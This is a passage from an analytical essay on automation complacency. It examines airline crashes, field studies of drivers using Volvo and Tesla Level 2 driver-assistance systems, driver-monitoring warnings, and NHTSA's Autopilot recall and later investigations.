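But real supervisors don't seem to do this calculation very well. Participants in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* supervised three displays side by side, which were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. The least reliable display was wrong six times as often as the most reliable, so it deserved more attention, but eye-tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally. This is a problem for Moray and Inagaki if we read them as describing how people behave rather than how they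 should behave. It also fits poorly with the on-ramp hypothesis, because participants did not neglect the most reliable display.

Defenders of the concept of complacency have a stronger answer, which is that the supervisor does not know p, the fraction of trips on which the automation fails. She has to estimate it, mostly from her own experience, and a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. The chance of n trips in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, so a system that fails on one trip in a hundred still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean trips. After 300 clean trips, a driver can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in a hundred, but in the example with L = 1,000 she needs to know that it is below one in a thousand. That takes about 3,000 clean trips, or four years at two trips a day. She could rely on published accident figures instead, if they cover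 her roads and the current version of the software.

Her record also has to be accurate. The participants who missed the automation's mistakes in *Near-Perfect Automation* would have recorded none, and so would have estimated p too low. Using that estimate, they would decide to check less, notice fewer failures, and lower their estimate further. The error is difficult for them to correct because each step is reasonable given what they believe.

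The loss may also fall on other people. Suppose a failure causes losses of 1,000, of which the supervisor bears 50 and pedestrians and passengers bear the rest. At p = 0.01, a check prevents an expected loss of 10, but only 0.5 of that is hers, and the check costs her 1. If she considers only her own interests, she won't check, even if she calculates correctly. Better information about the failure rate would not change her decision, although fines or liability might.

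### Two crashes

The 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 led airlines to introduce the altitude callout. The crew were approaching Miami on a December night when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that altitude and turned their attention to the light. Someone apparently pushed against a control column hard enough to release the altitude hold, and the aircraft began to sink so gently that nobody noticed. A chime sounded at the flight engineer's station, but he had gone below to look at the wheel. Seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades, the first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board.

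The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes, and found that the faulty light had distracted them. The crew clearly checked too little, since a glance at the altimeter takes about a second and the aircraft and everyone in it were at risk. The first officer's question suggests that he had assumed the autopilot was holding the altitude. The autopilot also made the distraction possible, since without it one of the pilots would have had to fly instead of working on the light.

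Still, the investigators' account explains the crash without assuming complacency. The captain had not made sure that one pilot kept watching the instruments while the others dealt with the light, and an airline can fix that with a rule assigning those tasks. Calling the crew complacent adds the claim that they neglected the autopilot because it had been reliable. That may be true, but people absorbed in a problem also neglect things they have no particular reason to trust.

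Asiana Airlines Flight 214 fits the concept of complacency less well. In July 2013 a Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather, too high at first. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. With those settings, the autothrottle no longer held the aircraft at its chosen speed, but he didn't realise this. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, well below its target of 137, and struck the sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

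The autothrottle worked as its designers intended, so a pilot who judged it by its failure rate would have had no reason to check it. He needed to consider how likely he was to have misunderstood which mode he was in. The Safety Board listed expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation as likely causes of the poor airspeed monitoring. It also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for explaining the system inadequately. The term "complacency" would cover only one of those causes and draw attention away from the manuals, which were easier to fix.

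Complacency also tends to become a circular explanation after a crash. An investigator knows the crew missed something, infers that they were complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason they missed it. To test that explanation, the investigator would need to know how often the same crew checked on ordinary flights, and how often crews in general do. Casner and Schooler's pilots missed a quarter of their altitude callouts, so the kind of check missed in the minutes before an accident may also be missed on many flights that land safely.

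## How drivers change over weeks and months of assisted driving

Crash investigators rarely know how the people involved behaved on ordinary days. Researchers can study drivers' everyday behavior by fitting cameras in their cars and recording weeks of commuting and errands. If the first premise of the on-ramp hypothesis is right, these recordings should show people watching the road less with assistance on as the weeks pass, and this decline should be larger than any decline when they drive manually.

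Even a clear decline in attention could have several causes. Suppose a driver grips the wheel through every bend in her first week with a Level 2 car, and by her fifth week eats breakfast at 70 miles an hour. Her alarm may have worn off because nothing bad happened, which is habituation. She may have learned that the car can handle the straight stretch before her exit but not the exit itself, where the lane markings disappear. Or she may be eating because the car's steering frees her hands and eyes.

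Habituation takes repeated exposure, and it could dull a driver's attention at an exit as much as on a straight road. If she is instead learning what the car can handle, she should look away more on the straight but watch the exit as closely as ever. Freed attention could change her behavior immediately, since she could start eating the first time she switches the system on. The hypothesis requires habituation, or at least some effect that builds up with use and lowers her attention more than the car's abilities justify.

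### The first Volvo trial

The best-known trial comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, and the AgeLab at MIT. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) describes ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also keeps the car centred in its lane. Volvo intended drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel. After a training session, the volunteers drove as they would in their own cars and used the automation when they liked.

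The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled a phone or the car's electronics, or took both hands off the wheel. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, later re-analysed the data from these drivers and added eating, grooming and handling other objects. Trained analysts coded the behavior from video, ignoring anything shorter than half a second, and the team included only driving above 25 miles an hour on motorways and similar roads. These measures are only a rough guide to attention, since a driver can watch the road while eating or daydream with both hands on the wheel.

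In the first two weeks, the drivers were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it. They spent 5.7% of their Pilot Assist time on phones, food and other distractions, against 12.1% of their manual driving time. In the last two weeks, the figures were 18.8% and 16.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the increase with Pilot Assist was therefore a loss of initial caution. The share of Pilot Assist time with both hands off the wheel grew proportionally more, from 0.5% to 6.2%.

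With adaptive cruise control alone, the same drivers were less distracted than in manual driving throughout the month. Only four of the ten used it alone once they knew both systems, and they did so infrequently, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). Cruise control also gives drivers weeks of uneventful use but still leaves them to steer, so their lower distraction is weak evidence for freed attention over habituation. Another ten volunteers drove a Range Rover Evoque with cruise control but no lane centring. They looked at or picked up their phones more often with cruise control on, and did so increasingly as they got used to it. The researchers left these drivers out of the revised paper because they had not rechecked the Evoque data as they had the Volvo data.

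### What "12 times as likely" meant

When it announced the results, IIHS said that drivers used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. This figure is easy to mistake for the change over the month, because the sentence before it in the announcement compares the end of the study with the beginning.

The researchers later found errors in the video coding and recoded all the Volvo footage. In Reagan and colleagues' re-analysis, the odds of driving with both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17.4 times those in manual driving and 9.55 times those with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The correction notice replaces 12 with 17 but describes this as a comparison with the start of the study, which is probably a slip because the 17.4 figure is a comparison with manual driving.

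Neither number is quite what the premise needs. The drivers also took their hands off more in manual driving as the month went on, by a factor of 2.07, perhaps because they had got used to the car or the cameras. Dividing one increase by the other gives the part that is specific to Pilot Assist:

9.55 / 2.07 ≈ 4.6

A factor of 4.6 would still be a large change, but it is based on very little driving. The ten drivers supplied a total of 1.6 hours of usable Pilot Assist footage in the first two weeks and 1.0 hour in the last two. Hands-free driving made up 6.2% of that last hour, which is less than four minutes. The average hands-free spell lasted 11 seconds, so the result depends on about 20 spells, and one or two relaxed drivers could have produced most of them. The 95% confidence interval around the 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88.

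### Two more groups

Reagan and colleagues applied the same analysis to 19 more people who drove the same two cars. The table shows the share of time that drivers spent on phones, car controls, food, grooming and similar activities. Group A is the original ten drivers.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, first and second half |
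|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Group B's drivers, like group A's, started out careful and became more distracted, but in a different way. They kept their hands on the wheel and used electronics less than before, while eating, grooming and similar activities rose from 1.1% to 24.0% of their Pilot Assist time. That 24.0% is only about nine minutes of the 0.6 hours of footage, so a few long meals could account for it.

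Group C's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that attention wears away over weeks. Its drivers were distracted for about a third of their Pilot Assist time from the start. Their odds of distraction with Pilot Assist were 2.25 times as high as in manual driving in the first half of the month and 1.34 times as high in the second, so the gap narrowed if anything. This group, which showed no increase, also supplied most of the trial's evidence, with 25.9 of the 31.5 hours of Pilot Assist driving.

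Habituation could still explain group C if it depends more on hours of use than on days. Drivers in groups A and B averaged about 17 minutes of recorded Pilot Assist driving in the whole month. Drivers in group C averaged two hours in the first two weeks, so at a steady rate they would have passed 17 minutes on about the second day. Any initial caution could have disappeared within days, and a comparison of two-week periods would not show the change. If an hour-by-hour analysis of the first week showed these drivers reaching for their phones within minutes of first using the system, freed attention would be the better explanation.

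The groups differed in several other ways too. Volvo's dealer updated the software before group B started and again before group C. The first update made the steering assistance cut out less often, and the second made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. For group C, the researchers also recruited people who drove at least 100 miles a week on highways and changed the training. Groups A and B heard mainly about how the systems worked and where they failed, while group C heard about the benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate them. Group C's training may have made drivers less cautious from the start, leaving less room for their caution to decline. Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the team could not be sure whether the software had made the difference.

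In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) call group C's behavior unexpected and suggest that it came from frequent driving on the roads where the system works best. If so, group C had quickly learned how well Pilot Assist works on those roads, but they may not have learned enough to justify spending a third of their time on other things.

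The increase in groups A and B may also be partly due to drivers who tried Pilot Assist cautiously, didn't like it and gave it up. Their careful driving counts towards the first two weeks but not the last two, so average distraction could rise even if no driver became more distracted. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerated the original result. To rule this out, they would have to compare only people who kept using the system.

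McDonnell and colleagues, whose work Reagan and colleagues discuss, found a pattern that fits learning better. They measured drivers' mental workload on their first drive with a Level 2 system and again on the same roads after six weeks of use. Workload with the system fell only on the simpler interstate. After six weeks, workload was also higher with automation than without it, which is hard to explain if drivers had stopped supervising.

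All the Volvo recordings were made between November 2016 and May 2019, so even the 2025 paper describes a system that is now old. The early version of Pilot Assist often stopped steering in curves or at exits without lane markings, which regularly showed drivers its limits. A system that handles whole trips shows its limits less often and is used for far more hours, so people may lose their caution faster. Some evidence comes from a second IIHS and MIT study with a newer car, in which 14 drivers new to Tesla's Autopilot looked away more around its attention reminders as the month went on.

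### Owners and borrowers

Four weeks may be too short to see lasting habits. The AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) compares recordings from the Washington, D.C., area of 30 people who drove their own cars for about a year and 120 people who borrowed a car for four weeks. All the cars could control speed and steering together.

With both functions on, the owners' odds of doing something unrelated to driving with their hands or eyes were 80% higher than when they drove without automation. They also looked away more often and for longer. The borrowers were more likely to look away when they drove without automation. Dunn and her co-authors suggest that new users go through a novelty phase, in which they test the system and don't yet trust it, and may later rely on it too much. The borrowers resemble groups A and B in their first two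 weeks with the Volvo.

But the report compares different people, so it can't show that borrowers would come to behave like owners over time. The owners had chosen cars with this technology, and people who want a car that steers itself may also want to do other things while driving. The borrowers, unlike the owners, had detailed training, and they may have taken more care with a car that wasn't theirs.

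*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) apparently describes the same 120 drivers as the borrowers. It covered 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both functions on, and found that drivers' activities other than driving were unrelated to whether they were using the automation. So it is doubtful that the borrowers were more careful when using automation, though neither analysis found them less careful.

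More distraction did not clearly mean more danger either. After adjusting for exposure, the AAA Foundation report found no significant difference between the owners' rates of safety-critical events with automation on and off. The borrowers had a higher rate with it on, possibly because they were exploring what the system could do, but Russell and colleagues found no such relationship. Most of these events were near-crashes, and the borrowers in the AAA Foundation data had only 54.

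### Where Tesla drivers look

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) measured drivers' glances around 290 occasions when they switched off Autopilot, an older Level 2 system, on the highway without any emergency. Drivers looked away from the road for longer before they switched it off than after. With Autopilot on, their most frequent off-road glances were down or to the centre of the dashboard and were unrelated to driving. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds, the time a car at 70 miles an hour takes to travel about 63 metres. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between glances.

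Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements*, cite a larger figure, a 425% increase in the proportion of glances longer than two seconds with Autopilot on. Long glances could still be a small share of the total, since a rise from 2% to 10.5% would be a 425% increase. The average glance became 0.3 seconds longer.

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), the same MIT team followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to find out when the change begins. Glances downwards and to the centre of the dashboard increased immediately after drivers engaged Autopilot, as did the proportion of hands-free driving, which rose by 32%. Both changes lasted until the driver was about to take over again.

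A change that appears as soon as drivers switch on Autopilot can't be a vigilance decrement, which takes minutes to develop. It looks more like an effect of Autopilot freeing up attention. But it could also be a habit formed over months, because these drivers already owned their cars and may have learned to relax whenever Autopilot is on. To find out, researchers would need to record the same owners switching on Autopilot in their first week and again a year later.

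### Drivers who took over in time

The main evidence on the other side comes from Lex Fridman and his colleagues at MIT in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, 8,729 of them in situations that might have led to a crash. In every one of those situations, the people reviewing the recordings agreed that the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. The paper calls this "functional vigilance", which includes a driver's ability to notice critical signals and her judgement about when and where to switch from driving by hand to supervising the automation.

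This is compatible with the glance studies, because a driver can read a message on an empty stretch and still look up well before a merge. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers acted before the problem arose in about 90% of the tricky situations. If so, they had a good idea of where Autopilot would struggle, as we would expect if they had been learning.

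Fridman and his colleagues looked for lapses only among disengagements. If a driver missed a hazard but Autopilot dealt with it, or the other car moved away, there was no disengagement to review. Apart from crashes, of which there were none in the data, the method could detect only lapses that ended in a late takeover. Even for those lapses, finding none in 8,729 tricky situations doesn't show that they never happen. If drivers responded too late in one of every 2,900 such situations, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no late responses in a sample that size.

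In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer also objected to the sample. The MIT team recruited owners through flyers, word of mouth and online forums, including one known for its enthusiasm for Tesla. Enthusiasts might drive well for the cameras to make Autopilot look good. People who borrowed MIT's cars had to pass criminal and driving record checks and received more training than an ordinary buyer. Niedermeyer openly dislikes Fridman's work, but his objections are reasonable.

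He also points to an explanation in the paper. Autopilot made frequent mistakes in those years, and drivers experimented with it on roads it wasn't meant for, so they may have stayed vigilant because they knew how it failed. This fits the flight-simulation experiments, in which people caught more failures when the software's reliability varied. The result may therefore not hold for systems that make fewer mistakes. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. That is weak evidence unless we know how many miles experienced users drive, since they could have most of the accidents simply because they do most of the driving.

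### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Researchers who count glances assume that a driver who looks at a hazard will respond to it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on a track in Sweden. Participants supervised a Volvo as it steered itself smoothly behind another car for 30 minutes, at up to 70 kilometres an hour. Then the car in front swerved and revealed either a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead. For 76 of the participants, the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

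All 76 drivers had instructions on the car's limits, and 60 had classroom training that included objects in the lane as an example. Reminders kept their eyes on the road. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the recordings in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that the drivers who crashed reacted later at every stage, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no difference. Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

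A camera would have classed these drivers as attentive just before they crashed, so studies of glances and hands can miss a driver's failure to supervise. But glances over the whole drive were still informative. Pipkorn and colleagues report that about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour.

Half an hour is far too short to test what happens over months, but it shows how quickly people can start to leave decisions to a car that drives well. That makes Group C's early distraction less surprising. The setting may have encouraged it, since the participants worked for Volvo and had a safety driver in the back seat, and some said afterwards that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Victor and colleagues also had no manual driving group, so some of the crashes might have happened without automation. *Hazard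 perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, made that comparison and found that drivers took their first evasive action later with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and with less time left before a collision.

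## Whether warnings, cameras and shared steering keep drivers attentive

The drivers in these trials may have become less attentive because their cars did not prevent it. A better-designed car might detect when a driver's attention lapses and warn her until she looks back at the road, however long she has owned it. If so, the first premise of the on-ramp hypothesis holds for badly designed systems, not for supervised automation in general.

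### What a car can detect

A car can't measure attention directly, so it measures behavior that usually accompanies it. A torque sensor registers the force a driver uses to turn the steering wheel, so it can miss a hand that rests on the rim without moving it. A capacitive sensor registers touch instead. A camera facing the driver can track where her eyes or head are pointing. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of these can determine what she is thinking about.

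Steering-wheel torque is a particularly weak sign of attention. In many of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA was examining in 2022, drivers had their hands on the wheel as Tesla requires but did nothing to avoid the crash, according to Fortune (2022). Where video existed, NHTSA judged that they should have seen the emergency vehicles ahead an average of eight seconds before impact. A camera gives a better sign of attention because it can detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone. But it would still have classified as attentive the drivers on the Swedish test track who hit an object while looking straight at it.

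When the sensors suggest a lapse, most systems start with a mild warning and make it stronger if the driver doesn't respond. Designers start gently to avoid annoying the driver or startling them into braking or swerving. A driver looking elsewhere may miss a dashboard light, so later warnings add sound or vibration. Some cars eventually slow down, usually while still steering within the lane, and then lock the driver out of the system for a while. The lockout gives drivers who would ignore a noise a reason to respond.

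The 2020 Tesla Model 3 first showed a silent warning on the central screen, with a small grey icon, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon usually turned red and a tone sounded. More tones followed, and finally the car slowed and disabled Autopilot's steering for the rest of the drive. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 470 metres in 15 seconds. Warnings this slow can end a long spell of inattention but can't interrupt a four-second glance at a phone.

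### A month of Autopilot reminders

Mueller and her colleagues at IIHS and MIT studied how people adapt to these warnings. They lent Model 3s to 14 drivers, 12 of them men, who had never used a Level 2 system. After 90 minutes of training, each drove one for a month. Autopilot monitored them only through the torque sensor, although the cars had cabin cameras.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. A first-stage warning lasted three seconds on average, and drivers usually ended it by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings went beyond the first stage, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

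| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Escalations fell by 64%, but first-stage reminders rose by 26%. If drivers had become more attentive, both should have fallen. Mueller and colleagues had suggested beforehand that this combination would appear if drivers learned the timing of the warnings. A driver who knows how long she has before a warning escalates can do something else until the first reminder, respond to it, and go back to what she was doing, so she gets many reminders but few escalations.

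The video fits this explanation. The researchers coded each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it. The share of that time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. They also looked away from the road more, did more things unrelated to driving, and took their hands off again sooner once the warning stopped, according to IIHS. Its president, David Harkey, said that if you train people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do just that.

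Escalations may have fallen partly because drivers learned how firmly to move the wheel, without becoming more or less attentive. Some early escalations may have come from drivers who were already holding it but not moving it firmly enough. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the warnings, compared with 43% in the fourth. They also had a hand on the wheel at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences in which analysts could see their hands.

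The study is small, and one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the last column of the table mostly reflects that driver. The fall in escalations was statistically significant only in the fourth week. The researchers coded video only around warnings, so drivers could have watched the road well during the long stretches in between. Without a comparison with manual driving, we can't tell how much of the change came from Autopilot and how much from getting used to the car.

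Longer experience seems to support this. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports interviews with 103 testers of an early version of Full Self-Driving. It concludes that drivers became complacent over time with Autopilot, especially on simple highways, and it questions how well the torque sensor works. However, the interviews rely on people's recollections of their own behavior, and early testers are not typical drivers.

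Warnings do change behavior, but drivers learn to do whatever makes the warning stop. Cameras may work better because drivers have to look at the road to stop the warning, which is more useful than nudging the wheel. Drivers might still learn how long they can look away before the camera triggers a warning. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the month-long study in a car that monitors drivers' eyes, and record each drive in full.

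### Letting the driver steer as well

Another approach is to let the driver share the steering. Some Level 2 systems stop steering when the driver turns the wheel, while others keep helping as she moves the car within its lane. The second design, which IIHS calls cooperative steering, makes stepping in easier because she doesn't have to switch the system back on afterwards. It might also reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, since she does a little of the driving herself.

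IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one of four systems.

| | Driver must keep hands on the wheel | Hands-free driving allowed in some conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps helping when the driver steers | Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Ford BlueCruise |
| Stops steering when the driver steers | Tesla Autopilot | General Motors Super Cruise |

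The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's point of view in a car of the make they owned. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car passed a pickup and trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. In a third, the pickup had been weaving in and out of its lane. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

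Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free when the car passed the steady pickup, and 48% less likely when it passed the weaving one. They were also 26% more likely to say they would steer away from the steady pickup and 29% more likely to say so for the weaving one. On the clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about staying hands-free.

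A rule requiring hands on the wheel doesn't easily explain this difference, since each group included one system with such a rule and one without. But with only two brands in each group, the results could reflect what kind of person buys a Ford or a Tesla. The percentages are also relative, so "48% less likely" could mean 26% of owners rather than 50%, or about 5% rather than 10%, which would have very different effects on road safety.

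Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggested that people become reluctant to steer when they have to keep reactivating the system. That is plausible, but she also found that most owners thought their system kept helping when they steered, including many whose system did not. People who were tired of switching it back on should have noticed that it went off. Mueller answers that the design may influence drivers without their noticing.

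The survey also measured what people said they would do after watching a clip chosen to worry them. Even a driver who would certainly grab the wheel if she saw a weaving trailer has to notice it first. The survey didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether cooperative steering slows the drift into inattention over weeks.

### When drivers do step in

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a set of 16,446 twenty-second clips of real driving in which a Level 2 system switched off and the driver took control. The clips cover 364 drivers and 99 car models. About two-thirds show the carmaker's own system, and the rest show openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars. The researchers excluded takeovers made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206 clips.

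They measured the safety margin as time to collision, the time before the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed:

time to collision = s / c

Time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before.

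Even a prompt driver would usually produce this result, so it isn't a sign that drivers make things worse or react too late. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 8 metres per second, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. If nobody brakes, a second later the gap is 32 metres and the time to collision is 4 seconds. To stop it falling, the driver has to decelerate relative to the lorry by more than the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which is 1.6 metres per second squared at the start. Her brakes take a moment to reach that deceleration, and the time to collision keeps falling until they do.

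Pressing the brake is also a common way to switch these systems off. In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged, though typically only 0.08 seconds before. The system therefore usually disengages near the start of the driver's intervention, before braking has had time to work. The figure also drops from 78.5% to 62.5% when the sample includes all 3,827 takeovers with measurements before and after, even those where the gap was no longer closing.

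The recordings show that avoiding a collision takes time even after the driver acts. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the 2,031 conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five, counting a conflict as over when the margin returned to its earlier level or the car stopped closing. A driver who looks up late has less of that time. In a separate review of dangerous-looking takeovers, the researchers found 323 cases of rapid closing, and the time to collision fell below two seconds in 40% of them.

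The recordings can't show whether the driver prevented a crash, because nobody knows what the system would have done if she had left it on. The released video shows only the road, so it doesn't reveal how long she had been watching. Every clip also contains a takeover, so the recordings leave out the drivers who matter most to the first premise, those who should have taken over and never did.

### The Autopilot recall

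NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarizes an investigation of 956 reported crashes involving Teslas. NHTSA excluded about half because there was too little information, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Of the other 467, 211 were collisions with something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In another 145, cars left slippery roads. In the remaining 111, drivers accidentally cancelled Autopilot's steering and the car left the road. Cooperative steering, which stays on when the driver moves the wheel, might have prevented some of these.

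NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse of Autopilot that Tesla could have foreseen apparently played a role. It blamed a mismatch between how much Autopilot could do and a "weak driver engagement system". This partly supports the argument for better design, because NHTSA thought better safeguards would have prevented some of these crashes. But the count doesn't show how often Autopilot drivers fail to respond, or whether they fail more often than people driving by hand.

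Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to update their software. The update made warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen in some models. It also tightened checks on drivers just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

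NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes how the agency closed its first investigation in April 2024 and opened a second into whether Tesla's recall had worked. Twenty updated cars had already crashed in the same ways as before, though NHTSA listed no injuries. In tests with the cabin camera unable to see the driver, the agency found that the update did not change when the warnings began. One change was meant to make it more obvious when the driver had cancelled the steering by accident, but it was optional and easy to switch off. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

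Even a very good remedy would leave some crashes, so twenty crashes don't prove that the recall failed. A more useful measure is crashes per mile with and without the update. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage needed to make that comparison, and for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings the cars had displayed. The warning counts will be hard to interpret, because the drivers Mueller studied got more first-stage warnings as they relaxed. NHTSA does not appear to have closed this second investigation, which covers Autopilot but not Full Self-Driving.

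### Asleep under Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving now raises the same problem in a more capable system. In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos, 17 of them posted that year, of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had tested how well the cabin camera works when its view of the driver is poor, and what findings would lead to a recall. He wanted a written answer by 30 September (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, 2026).

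NHTSA was already investigating Full Self-Driving for other reasons. It opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars over traffic violations in October 2025 and stepped up another, of 3.2 million cars over poor visibility, in March 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Reports of sleeping drivers have continued since the letter. Fadilpasic's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (2026) reports that police in Ottawa charged a Model Y driver in November for sleeping at the wheel, with a penalty of 490 Canadian dollars.

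These reports show that the safeguards sometimes fail completely, but they are weak evidence of how often. Some videos may be staged, and most people who doze off don't film themselves. The number of videos could also rise because more people use the system. Drivers also fell asleep before cars could steer themselves, though an ordinary car tends to run off the road sooner when its driver is asleep.

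In *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, Popa (2026) reports that one of the owners NBC interviewed said he sleeps while the car drives, and that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". His reason closely matches the on-ramp hypothesis. He has decided for himself that the car needs no supervisor, which goes further than watching it less. But this is one man's explanation of his own behavior, and he may have been unusually willing to take risks from the beginning.

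Krishnamoorthi also objected to messages that Tesla reportedly began showing in 2025. One read, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." NHTSA has also told Tesla it is concerned about promoting the system to drowsy drivers, since Tesla's own manuals require drivers to be attentive. The safer advice is to stop and rest. Tesla's message instead encourages drowsy drivers to take on a monitoring job that even well-rested people find hard to keep up, although those who are going to keep driving anyway may be safer if the car helps to steer.

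### The product's name

German officials have objected to Tesla's product names for a decade. DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016) reports that the transport regulator called "Autopilot" misleading and asked Tesla to stop using the word in its advertising. On 6 October 2026, the Transport Ministry also called "Full Self-Driving" misleading, because the driver must always pay attention. Tesla had offered the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, in talks with the transport minister, who now supports the system's use across the EU.

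Tesla changed little else in its marketing. Lambert found that the new German page was a translation of the American one with a different product name. Tesla still promises there that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and it ends the page with a section called "The future is autonomous" that promotes its driverless taxis. In the US, Tesla still sells the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

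A misleading name could plausibly make drivers who are new to the system expect too much of it. Researchers could use the name change in Europe to test this by comparing people who first used the system under each name, though other differences between the groups could make the result less clear. In the Netherlands, for instance, drivers have to pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. The name probably matters less to someone who has used the system for a year, because they have their own experience of how the car drives.

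## When trust in automation is warranted

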